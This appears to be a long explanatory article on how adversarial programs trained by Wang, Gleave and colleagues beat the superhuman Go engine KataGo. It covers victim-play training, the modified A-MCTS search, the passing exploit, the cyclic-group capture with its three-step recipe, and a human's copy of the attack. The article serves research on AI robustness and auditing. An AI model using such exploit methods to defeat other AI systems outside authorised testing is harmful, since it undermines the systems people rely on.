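# How weaker opponents beat superhuman Go engines, and what that implies for auditing AI

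## What is KataGo, and in what sense is it superhuman?

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays Go, the East Asian board game in which two players compete to surround territory. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street published it in 2019, and professionals and hobbyists have since used it to practise and to analyse their games. In ordinary play it is stronger than any human. In 2022 researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that this program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a setting that plays well above the level of the best humans.

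The second program plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, over more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS. (Lower kyu numbers mean stronger players.) The weak program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the weak program. Game theorists call a loop like this non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. They call the system being searched for failures the victim, and a program trained only to beat that victim the adversary.

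### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, starting with Black. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari, and its owner must usually act at once or lose it.

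An eye is an empty point, or a small patch of empty points, that a group encloses. If White surrounds a black group with one eye, White can fill the outside liberties and then play in the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. This fails if the group has two separate eyes, because a white stone in either eye would have no liberties while the black group still had one in the other. A group is alive if it can secure two eyes whatever the opponent does. Otherwise it is normally dead, even while its stones remain on the board, though it may still escape by connecting to a living group or capturing some of the stones around it. Wu's formal rules for KataGo also define a stricter category, pass-alive groups, which the opponent could not capture even with unlimited consecutive moves.

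Some captures could repeat forever. If Black takes a single stone, White may be able to take the capturing stone straight back and restore the earlier position. The ko rule forbids that immediate recapture. White has to play elsewhere first, usually with a threat that Black must answer, and may then retake. Players call this a ko fight. The broader superko rule bans any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

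A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs need a rule that works without agreement, so Wang and colleagues used a modified version of the rules in Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* (2014). Under the original rules, each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point from which paths through empty points reach only their stones. Dead stones stay on the board unless they have been captured. A single black stone stranded in a large white area, which two humans would remove without discussion, can therefore stop White from scoring the empty points around it. The modified version reduces this problem slightly by removing stones trapped inside pass-alive areas before the count. KataGo had trained on these modified rules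 at least as often as on any other set, so they were not new to it.

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensating points called komi. In these experiments komi was 6.5, and the half point rules out ties. When players differ in strength, the weaker takes Black and starts with handicap stones, which are extra moves made before White's first. Wang and colleagues think a professional given nine handicap stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

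### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in Go without using human game records. It combines a neural network that quickly judges a position with a search that tests the judgement by looking ahead. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the network to a human player's intuition and the search to the player working out what would happen next.

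*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo's network. Its inputs are the stones on the board, the last five moves, the rules and komi, and a few features that ordinary code computes beforehand, such as which stones have one, two or three liberties. Its outputs are called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates who will win. Wu added further heads, which predict such things as who will own each point at the end, because a network trained only on wins and losses gets no direct information about which part of the board decided the game.

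KataGo's search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and moves down the tree, favoring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has hardly tried. When the pass reaches a position not yet in the tree, the value head evaluates it, and the search updates the averages of all the positions on the path with the result. After the last pass, KataGo generally plays the move that the search explored most. The number of positions that the search examines before a move is its number of visits. At one visit there is no search, and KataGo plays straight from the policy head. More visits make it stronger and slower.

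Both heads learn through self-play, in which copies of the same program play each other. KataGo began by playing random moves. At each stage, the current network plays itself, using search on both sides. The policy head then learns to reproduce the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict the winner. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples. Because the opponent improves at the same rate, the games are never too hard or too easy to learn from. In Wu's 2019 run, a new network replaced the old one only after winning at least 100 of 200 games against it.

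KataGo's 2019 training run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. The final network won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with both sides using 1,600 visits per move. It had trained with about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. Wang and colleagues later attacked a network they call Latest, which came from a much longer training effort that ran partly on volunteers' computers and used about thirty times as much computation as the 2019 run.

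### How strong it is

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of Latest indirectly, through a chain of matches between programs. They expressed it in Elo, a rating system in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. A player rated *d* points above another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their games, so a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The chain starts from a website's ratings of professionals, the highest of which was then 3845.

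| Link in the chain | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Strongest human player | 3845 |
| ELF OpenGo, prototype network, 80,000 visits (assumed to win at least 90% against that player) | 4245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final network, 80,000 visits (about 150 points stronger) | 4395 |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 80,000 visits (treated as equal to ELF's final network) | 4395 |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 1,600 visits (about 834 points weaker) | 3561 |
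| Latest without search (27 wins in 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits) | 2738 |

A rating of 2738 is that of a weak professional. Search quickly makes Latest stronger. At 8 visits its rating is about 3063, within the world's top 500. It becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits, and at 512 its rating is about 4500, more than 600 points above the best human. Under the Elo formula, a player with that large a lead would win about 98 games in 100.

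The only games against humans in this chain are twenty that ELF OpenGo played against four professionals ranked between third and thirtieth in the world. It won them all. Wang and colleagues concede that twenty straight wins establish only that its win rate was at least about 83 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Starting the chain from that lower figure would lower every later rating by a little over 100 points, but Latest at 512 visits would still be far ahead of any human. Extrapolating the effect of search from 1,600 to 80,000 visits could also introduce an error. That error would affect every rating for Latest, because Wang and colleagues calculated its ratings with search by adding the gain from search to its rating of 2738 without search.

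A second method produced a similar estimate of the network's strength without search. On the KGS server, three bots running a slightly earlier network with no search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, among humans who rank in Europe's top 100. Server rankings are rough evidence because people play less carefully there than in tournaments, some cheat by using programs, and a human can play the same bot repeatedly and adapt to it. Elsewhere in their paper, Wang and colleagues call the network without search competitive with top professionals, a stronger claim than either of their estimates supports.

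The whole chain assumes transitivity. If X is 150 points above Y and Y is 400 above Z, the method puts X 550 above Z without a single game between them. An Elo list cannot represent a loop at all. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against Latest at 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so a list built on those games would put a program of beginner's standard above 5100. The estimates hold for opponents who are trying to play good Go, and it is in this sense that KataGo is superhuman. (Whether the word should survive what the adversary did to it is disputed.)

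### Average case, worst case and exploitability

A system's average-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it usually gets, and its worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. A Go program's opponent helps create the positions the program gets, so the program's worst case is the opponent best able to beat it, even if that opponent does poorly against everyone else.

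Game theory measures this worst case by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gets against a fixed player than it would get if both sides played perfectly. Formally, the exploitability of a fixed player π is the largest value of *u*(σ, π) − *v* over all opponents σ, where *u*(σ, π) is σ's average payoff against π and *v* is the payoff to σ's side under perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *v* is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every round. A player who chooses at random, with equal probability for each option, has an exploitability of 0.

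Nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability, because the game has around 10^172 possible positions and finding the best opponent is infeasible. But any particular opponent's results give a lower bound. If each player takes Black and White equally often, perfect play gives each an average score of 0, so a 97.3 per cent win rate against Latest at 4,096 visits puts its exploitability at about 0.95 or more, out of a maximum of 1. Some exploitability was certain in advance, because no program plays Go perfectly, but it was not certain that it would be this large or that so poor a player could reveal it.

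### Why self-play promises more than it delivers

KataGo's training gave some reason to expect it to be hard to exploit. In every training game it faced a copy of itself that was trying to win, so if one copy had a weakness, the other could exploit it, and the next round of training should correct it. Theory partly supports this expectation. In fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies provably approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A player at such an equilibrium has an exploitability of 0, meaning that no opponent, however specialised, can do better against it than perfect play allows.

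The ideal version requires the best response among all possible strategies. KataGo's training searches more narrowly, mostly exploring moves that the network already rates well. Wu adds random noise to the policy at the first move of the search so that it also tries unexpected moves, but the copies will rarely complete a plan that needs many apparently worthless moves in a row. If neither copy completes the plan, there is no game from which either could learn that it works.

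Fictitious play also averages over the opponent's whole history, whereas KataGo plays its current self and learns from a moving window of recent games. In a non-transitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest version may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor each time without improving overall. Each new version would pass a test against only the previous one, like the test in Wu's 2019 run.

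Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A should mostly be confined to early training. Wang and colleagues count their result against this, since their loop includes KataGo, which beats professionals. But the other two players in the loop, the adversary and the amateur, are both weak. The ranking among strong all-round players may still be close to transitive, which is all that KataGo's Elo estimates require.

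## How can a program that plays Go badly learn to beat it?

A program that trains against KataGo instead of a copy of itself can search for weaknesses that KataGo's self-play missed. Other researchers had already tried this approach on simulated robots and a replica of AlphaZero.

### Earlier attacks on self-play programs

*Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues, dealt with two-player games between simulated robots, such as a penalty shootout and a contest between two humanoids in a round arena. The programs controlling the robots had learned through self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The attack kept one of these programs fixed and trained a new opponent to beat it. The new opponent could only move its own robot.

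Most other attacks on game-playing programs tamper with what the program observes. Lan and colleagues did this to KataGo in 2022 by adding two carefully chosen moves to the list of recent moves that its network receives. KataGo then played badly at up to 50 visits. Wang and colleagues preferred the robot researchers' approach, because an attacker who could force moves on KataGo could more simply make it resign. But the robots were well below human skill, and small disturbances to their movements were often enough to beat them. The robot results therefore didn't show whether self-play itself leaves such weaknesses or whether the robots' programs just weren't very good.

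Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, came to the same idea while trying to estimate exploitability in large games. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces a one-player problem, which a program can learn to solve by trial and error. Their method, approximate best response, trains a network to beat one fixed opponent and combines it with a tree search that uses the opponent's own policy.

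They first tested the method on games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In Liar's Dice and a simplified form of poker, the neural-network version recovered between 86 and 97 per cent of the true exploitability. In a much larger poker game, it recovered only 69 per cent against a player that always calls. A learned opponent can therefore miss some of what a perfect one would find, so failing to find an exploit does not prove that none exists.

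Timbers and colleagues then attacked their AlphaZero replica at Go. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90 per cent of games when the replica used no search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. The replica's strength is hard to establish because it is proprietary and had never played KataGo or a human. From its results against other programs, Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits its strength was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman.

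### Access and the measure of success

Michael Dennis, a member of Wang's team, built a board position that any human could easily win as Black. When KataGo played both sides from that position, Black lost 40 per cent of the games. No real game would reach such a position, so the team set out to train an opponent that could beat KataGo from an empty board.

That opponent, the adversary, can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one special advantage is gray-box access: it can run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but cannot see the network's weights (the numbers learned in training). Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has roughly the same access. KataGo's network is frozen throughout, so it doesn't learn from its losses.

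Wang and colleagues judged the attack by its win rate and by how much training it needed. Without the second measure, an attacker could "succeed" by training KataGo for longer than its makers had. They would also hesitate to count a more efficient way to train a good all-round player as an attack. They wanted a non-transitive result because it suggests the adversary has found a specific weakness. Timbers and colleagues had given another reason to measure training. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, but the first exploit should take far more effort to learn.

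### Victim-play

The adversary learns by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, a method Wang and colleagues call victim-play. It trains only on the positions where it was its own turn to move. Training on KataGo's turns as well would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

The adversary's network starts with random weights, because starting from KataGo's would have broken the rule against seeing them. Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would encourage the adversary to explore odd strategies, whereas a copy of KataGo might have just become a better Go player.

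A random player loses practically every game to KataGo, however, and a program that always loses learns little about which of its moves were better. The extra heads in KataGo's design, which the adversary shares, help a little because the network can learn to predict who will own each point at the end even from a lost game.

The larger part of the solution is a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. KataGo's developers have published saved versions of the network, called checkpoints, from throughout its training. The adversary first plays an early checkpoint and moves to a later one when it wins often enough. Once it reaches Latest, the opponent keeps the same network but gets more visits.

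Wang and colleagues trained two main adversaries in this way. The first faced six checkpoints, all without search, and moved to the next each time its win rate passed 50 per cent. The second went through 28 stages, starting against checkpoint 39, which had trained for about 45 million steps, compared with 11.8 billion for Latest. Eleven stages later it faced Latest at 2 visits, and from then on it needed a 75 per cent win rate to advance. The number of visits then doubled at most stages, up to 131,072.

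### How the adversary searches

Like KataGo, the adversary chooses its moves with a Monte Carlo tree search. When a pass of an ordinary search reaches a position *x* where it is the searching player's turn, it follows the move to the position *c* with the highest value of

V(*c*) + α · π(*x*, *c*) · √(S(*x*) − 1) / (1 + S(*c*)).

Here V(*c*) is the average evaluation of all the positions the search has examined from *c* onwards, and the second term is a bonus for moves that the search has examined little. In the bonus, π(*x*, *c*) is the probability that the policy head gives to the move, S(*x*) and S(*c*) count the positions examined so far from *x* and *c* onwards, and the constant α sets the weight given to exploration. The bonus shrinks as S(*c*) grows.

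On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the bonus instead of adding it and follows the move with the lowest total. It therefore models the opponent as choosing the move that is worst for the searching player, according to the searching player's own network. This is reasonable in self-play, because the opponent has the same network and is also searching.

The adversary's opponent, KataGo, has a different network and does not always find the best reply, so Wang and colleagues changed how the search treats the opponent's turns. Their method, Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), keeps the formula for the adversary's own turns. On KataGo's turns, the basic version runs KataGo's network on the position and picks a move at random according to the probabilities from the network's policy head. A move with a 30 per cent probability is picked in about 30 per cent of the search's passes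 through that position.

A smaller change is that the averages and counts include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move. This is probably because the adversary's network has never trained on positions where KataGo is to move, so its evaluations of them would be unreliable.

An invented example shows the difference. The adversary must choose between a trap and a solid move. The trap always wins if KataGo plays elsewhere and always loses if KataGo defends against it. KataGo's policy head gives playing elsewhere a probability of 90 per cent. The solid move wins 10 per cent of the time, because the adversary is a poor player.

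An ordinary search soon finds the defence. Suppose α is 1 and the adversary's own policy head rates KataGo's two replies as equally likely. Of the first 100 passes through the trap, the formula sends about 96 to the defence and 4 to the move elsewhere. The trap's average value is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and it falls towards 0 as the search continues. The solid move is worth 0.10, so an ordinary search chooses it and the adversary loses nine games in ten.

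A-MCTS draws KataGo's reply from KataGo's policy, so about 90 of the 100 passes go to the move elsewhere. The trap is then worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,

and the adversary plays it and wins nine games in ten. Its policy head then learns to reproduce the search's choice, as KataGo's does in self-play. After enough such games the network proposes traps of this kind by itself, and the search can concentrate on improving them.

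The same example shows why the adversary loses to amateurs. The trap is worth 0 against a person who always defends, so an adversary that has learned to rely on it loses every time.

### Predicting an opponent that also searches

Drawing moves from the policy head models KataGo almost exactly when it plays without search. The model is less accurate when KataGo searches, because the search may find replies that the policy head rates as unlikely. Suppose KataGo in the invented example searches a little and finds the defence in 95 games out of 100. The trap is now worth only 0.05, less than the solid move, but the basic version of A-MCTS still values it at 0.9. Wang and colleagues tested two more accurate versions alongside the basic one.

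| Version | How it predicts KataGo's move | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S (sample) | Draws from KataGo's policy head | 1 |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Averages the policy head's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as KataGo does, then draws | Up to 8 |
| A-MCTS-R (recursive) | Runs KataGo's own tree search | About as many as KataGo's visits |

A-MCTS-R would evaluate the trap correctly, but the computation it needs grows quickly. If the adversary examines 600 positions per move and KataGo uses 4,096 visits, choosing one move could take up to about 2.5 million runs of KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues included this version mainly to find out how much a better prediction could help.

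The S++ version of the adversary lost nine of the 50 games examined against KataGo at a million visits. In five of those nine, it had held a winning position and then made a mistake. Given those five positions, A-MCTS-R found a winning move in all of them. It needed to simulate only 10 visits of KataGo's search in two of the positions, but 100,000 in another. Even a rough simulation of the opponent's search can therefore help. For the fully trained adversary, S++ did no better than S, and the main results use S, which needs the least computation, with 600 visits per move.

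They also proposed, but did not report testing, a version in which a copy of KataGo's network learns to predict the moves KataGo plays after searching. This version would take little compute to run during a game, but making the copy would require access to KataGo's weights.

### The first adversary wins by passing

The first adversary, which Wang and colleagues call the pass-adversary, took 20.4 GPU-days to train, measured on Nvidia's V100 graphics processor. (One GPU-day is one processor running for a day.) That is 0.13 per cent of the computation they estimate was used to train Latest. After about 92,000 training games, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest playing without search.

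The adversary wins without much fighting. In the paper's sample game, it holds one corner with no KataGo stones in it and leaves scattered stones in the areas that KataGo controls. A human would call those stones dead and regard KataGo as far ahead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes in reply, and the game ends. Because nobody removes the dead stones, KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around them, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

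In a sample of 250 games, Latest passed in 247 and lost them all. It won the three games in which it did not pass. In every game, after its last move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by about 86. The adversary's value head was accurate. It predicted a 98.6 per cent chance of winning, and the adversary won 98.8 per cent of the games. A neural network can therefore learn to judge these positions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo had encountered too few like them in self-play.

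The attack works only in narrow conditions. As the adversary continued training against Latest, its win rate against checkpoint 127, the weaker version it had first trained against, fell to about 22 per cent. The attack also fails when Latest does even a modest search. When Latest used 8 visits, the adversary won about 15 per cent of games with the basic A-MCTS and about 88 per cent with the recursive version. By 32 visits, it could no longer exploit Latest with either.

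Some people suspected that these wins came from how the researchers had set up KataGo. KataGo has optional features that make it behave more like a human at the end of a game, including one that encourages it to pass when the result seems settled. If these features were on, they might have caused it to pass. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned these features off, and that KataGo lost under rules on which it had trained. According to Wu, games under rules of this kind made up between a few per cent and 20 per cent of its training data, depending on which small differences between rules one ignores. The network also receives the rules as an input, so it had the information needed to adapt its play to them.

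This reply shows that the losses were real, but the objection to the scoring rule remains. Most Go players would say that KataGo won these games and lost them only on a technicality that human players settle by agreement. The pass-adversary showed that KataGo misjudges when to pass under a computer scoring rule, which is a much smaller finding than a weakness in how it fights for groups of stones would be.

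### Removing the trick and attacking again

Wang and colleagues fixed the fault and ran the attack again. They changed KataGo's code so that it could not play inside its own pass-alive territory, which it could not lose, and could pass only when it had no legal moves outside that territory. With this patch, Latest won all 1,000 games against the pass-adversary. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the patch was meant to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack.

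The patch made little difference to KataGo's general strength. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. But the patch introduced a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups survive side by side because whichever player moves there first loses stones. Both players should therefore leave the area alone and pass if they have no useful move elsewhere. The patched KataGo cannot pass in that situation, so it plays into the seki and loses its stones. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights, learned to create such positions repeatedly. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original. Any attack trained against the patched version therefore had to be tested on the original too, in case it exploited only the patch.

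The second main adversary, the cyclic-adversary, passed that test. It plays at a beginner's level but beat KataGo at superhuman settings. It started again from random weights, trained only against patched opponents, and learned to win by capturing a large group that KataGo could have saved. The team didn't know that Go programs had trouble with groups of this kind until after training it. In this table the adversary always uses 600 visits per move.

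| Version of Latest | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Original | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 |

The scoring objection does not apply to these games, because the patched KataGo must play on until nothing is left to decide and the adversary wins by capturing stones. The adversary also does slightly better against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits than against the patched version, so it is not exploiting the patch.

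The bottom two rows are less certain than the others. The adversary won 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits, so its true win rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues also had KataGo run 1,024 search threads at once to finish those games in a reasonable time, and this usually makes a program weaker than the same number of visits on one thread. Still, the adversary won most of the games against a search of 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

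In the sample games on the project's website, the adversary usually wins by more than 100 points, and when it loses, it loses by at least that much. It gives up most of the board to set up one capture, so it has very little left if the capture fails.

### What the attack cost

Training the cyclic-adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single V100. By the same paper's estimate, this was 14 per cent of the computation used to train Latest, although the adversary played less than 2 per cent as many games (about 1 million, compared with about 57 million). Games took much more computation towards the end of the curriculum, when KataGo was examining tens of thousands of positions before each of its moves.

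The adversary made most of its gains in the first 1,200 or so GPU-days of training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first checkpoint that could beat Latest without search took 164 GPU-days. Against the patched Latest at 4,096 visits, the adversary was winning about 65 per cent of games after 750 GPU-days and 94 per cent by the end of that period. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days raised its win rate by less than two points, though they also prepared it for opponents that search more.

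Tseng and colleagues put the computation used to train the adversary at 10 per cent of KataGo's, while the 2023 paper puts it at 14 per cent. The adversary and the computation it used are the same in both papers, but the estimate for Latest changed because its training left no complete record of the computation used. By the end of the last stage with good records, training had used 6,730 GPU-days in total and produced 1.23 billion rows of data. Latest had trained on 2.90 billion rows, so Wang and colleagues scaled the computation up in proportion and got 15,881 GPU-days. They described this as a minimum because the later rows had probably taken more computation to produce.

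Tseng and colleagues tried to account for that extra cost. They left out the first 38.5 days of the recorded stage, when KataGo was generating its games with smaller and cheaper networks. The remaining days had cost 5,451 GPU-days and produced 761 million rows. They also estimated that each row Latest received after the recorded stage cost 1.25 times as much, because KataGo was by then searching more during self-play. This gives

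6,730 + (2.899 billion − 1.229 billion) × 1.25 × 5,451 / 761 million ≈ 21,700 GPU-days,

and 2,223 is about 10 per cent of that. The newer figure is probably closer to the truth, though it still assumes that the cost of a row rises in proportion to the amount of search.

### How weak was the adversary?

The adversary is very weak at ordinary Go, at about 17 kyu. The ranking games were slightly unfair to it, because it chose its moves as if its human opponents were Latest without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of those opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also does poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

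The adversary's network is also small, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels per block, compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels for Latest. Running it once takes about a fiftieth as much computation. The adversary also searches less, using 600 visits per move against as many as 10 million for KataGo. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not help and may have made it play slightly worse.

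These comparisons omit the adversary's use of KataGo itself. In both training and real games, whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it runs KataGo's own large network to predict the reply. A weak player therefore has a very strong player's help in predicting its opponent on every turn. In training, the adversary could also practise against saved versions of KataGo from almost every stage of its development, and it could try the same trick repeatedly against an opponent that never adapted.

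The cyclic-adversary's training used more than four times as much computation as KataGo's 2019 run, which took about 513 GPU-days and produced a network stronger than ELF OpenGo. The adversary remained a beginner at Go because it spent all of that training on a single opponent.

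## How does the winning trick work, and how did people copy it?

The cyclic-adversary lets KataGo take most of the board, then wins by capturing one very large group. This is a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a closed loop around some of the opponent's stones. In a cyclic attack, a player lures an engine into forming such a group, surrounds the group from outside and captures it.

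### One game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, analysed a typical win by the adversary in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the patch that stops it passing too early. The adversary played White and was a slightly earlier version than the one in the main results, trained for 498 million steps instead of 545 million.

The adversary opened badly. By move 9, KataGo's value head estimated Black's chance of winning at more than 90 per cent, and Wang and colleagues agree that a person playing Black in a high-level match would have had a large advantage.

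At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. The team suspects that this helped the adversary later. KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could apparently leave many of the adversary's moves there unanswered.

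From move 74, the adversary used its "dead" stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left, which took more than a hundred moves. Those KataGo stones had meanwhile linked up into a loop with no connection to its other groups. KataGo could have saved the loop with any of several simple moves, and would then have won by a huge margin. The team thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one.

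KataGo's last chance to save the group came at move 189, but it played elsewhere. (One sentence in the analysis attributes move 189 to the adversary, but KataGo, as Black, played the odd-numbered moves, and the diagram marks where it should have played instead.) The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's value head puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture and sometimes after swinging back and forth. FAR AI, the research organisation that several of the team belong to, describes another game in its *Game analysis*, in which KataGo used 4,096 visits. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 91 per cent at move 248, below 1 per cent at move 250 and above 99 per cent at move 254. It fell below 1 per cent again at move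 266, returned to 99 per cent at move 268 and dropped for good at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move.

### Why the group dies

A cyclic group can survive in the usual ways, by making two eyes or connecting to a living group, or by capturing the stones it encloses. If it cannot do either of the first two, the two sides race to fill each other's liberties.

In an invented example, Black's cyclic group has no eyes, no way out and six liberties. The white stones inside it also have six liberties, none shared with the black group, and the white stones outside are safe. Whoever moves first wins the race to capture. If it is Black's turn and Black plays elsewhere, White fills a liberty and is a move ahead, so Black loses even if it starts filling White's liberties immediately. White captures the group with its sixth move, which is the eleventh move after Black's mistake.

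KataGo makes this kind of mistake because its network greatly overestimates how safe the cyclic group is. KataGo therefore plays elsewhere while the adversary fills the group's liberties.

Wang and colleagues reduce the method to three steps:

1. Set up an inner group and let the engine surround it, or lure it into doing so, which creates the cyclic group.
2. Surround the cyclic group.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine's search finds the danger and the engine defends.

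Throughout, the attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. An essay from early 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, adds practical advice. The inner group should have just enough room to live. The outer stones don't need eyes of their own, as long as the engine's group can't break through them. The attacker can then start filling liberties even if they appear to be losing the race by an ordinary count, because the engine often answers with small, slack moves elsewhere.

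Strange play alone does not beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played around the edge of the board, in a spiral, at random or by mirroring KataGo's moves. None had much success against the patched Latest, even when Latest played without search. The cyclic attack also needs space. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 upwards, but it forms the loop and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

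### How the trap changed during training

The adversary did not start with cyclic groups. To see how its strategy developed, the team sampled games from about ten points in its training. At each point, an expert examined five games against each of four patched opponents: checkpoint 39, checkpoint 127 and Latest, all without search, and Latest with 4,096 visits.

Early on, the adversary often beat checkpoint 39 but improved only slowly against the others. It won by capturing groups whose liberties checkpoint 39 had misjudged, in many kinds of positions, and the expert could not find a consistent plan. At one stage the team considered stopping the run, according to a member's comment under the article by Gleave and colleagues. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the win rate jumped.

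By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly beating checkpoint 127 and Latest without search. It got them to build a large group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with ko fights and single white stones in atari. The large group was sometimes cyclic, but more often not. KataGo's decisive mistake was often to connect two of its groups by filling one of their last two liberties, after which the adversary captured everything. The traps were very short, and KataGo could usually save the group, or the important part of it, until just before the capture. When it searched with 4,096 visits, it won nearly every game.

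As this version of the attack improved against the stronger networks, it became less effective against the weaker checkpoint 39. The expert doubts that checkpoint 39 was any better at detecting the danger. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Latest made fewer of these moves, which is partly why it lost. Checkpoint 39 also captured many of the stones the adversary had left in atari.

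From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly used cyclic groups. It still struggled against Latest with 4,096 visits until nearly 500 million steps, probably because its traps were too short. Successful attacks against this opponent left at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture. Towards the end of training, the adversary set longer traps and began to win consistently against more search.

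The team measured this in two samples of 25 wins, counting the moves between KataGo's last chance and the fastest possible capture, plus any moves KataGo played to delay the capture. The average was 6.4 moves for the adversary trained for 498 million steps against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 for the fully trained adversary against KataGo at 10 million visits. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the samples differ in both the adversary's training and KataGo's search, so their effects can't be separated.

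### How the adversary loses

The adversary also set up a cyclic group, or one with a single stone missing, in all ten of its losses that the team examined. In four of them, it could have captured the group at once or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. It made some of these errors because it predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo had no search, and so did not expect it to defend. In the other six games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture the group. KataGo broke the encirclement by capturing some surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may not have been responding to the danger, since most of these moves were also ordinary ways to finish a game it was winning.

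An experienced Go player who commented under Gleave and colleagues' article noticed that the adversary often makes several blunders even after reaching a winning position. It wins only because KataGo does not punish them, as correct play would. The commenter suggests that the adversary never learned to avoid these blunders because it trained against opponents that rarely took advantage of them.

Human opponents do exploit the adversary's weaknesses. Tony Wang, a novice and the paper's first author, beat the fully trained version by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. In games against members of the public, that version ranked at about 17 kyu. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* (2023) reports that Pelrine told the *Financial Times* a person would find the encirclement "quite easy to spot".

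### Pelrine's own games

Pelrine then used the attack himself. Newspapers called him an amateur because he is not a professional, but he is a strong player. FAR AI gives his rank as 6 dan. (Dan grades are above kyu grades, and higher dan numbers mean stronger players.) The Financial Times placed him one level below the top amateur rank, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* tentatively compares him to an international master in chess. He is therefore far better than the adversary but much weaker than KataGo in an ordinary game.

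According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he studied records of the adversary's games beforehand rather than discovering the weakness himself, but had no help from a computer while playing. He said learning the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult".

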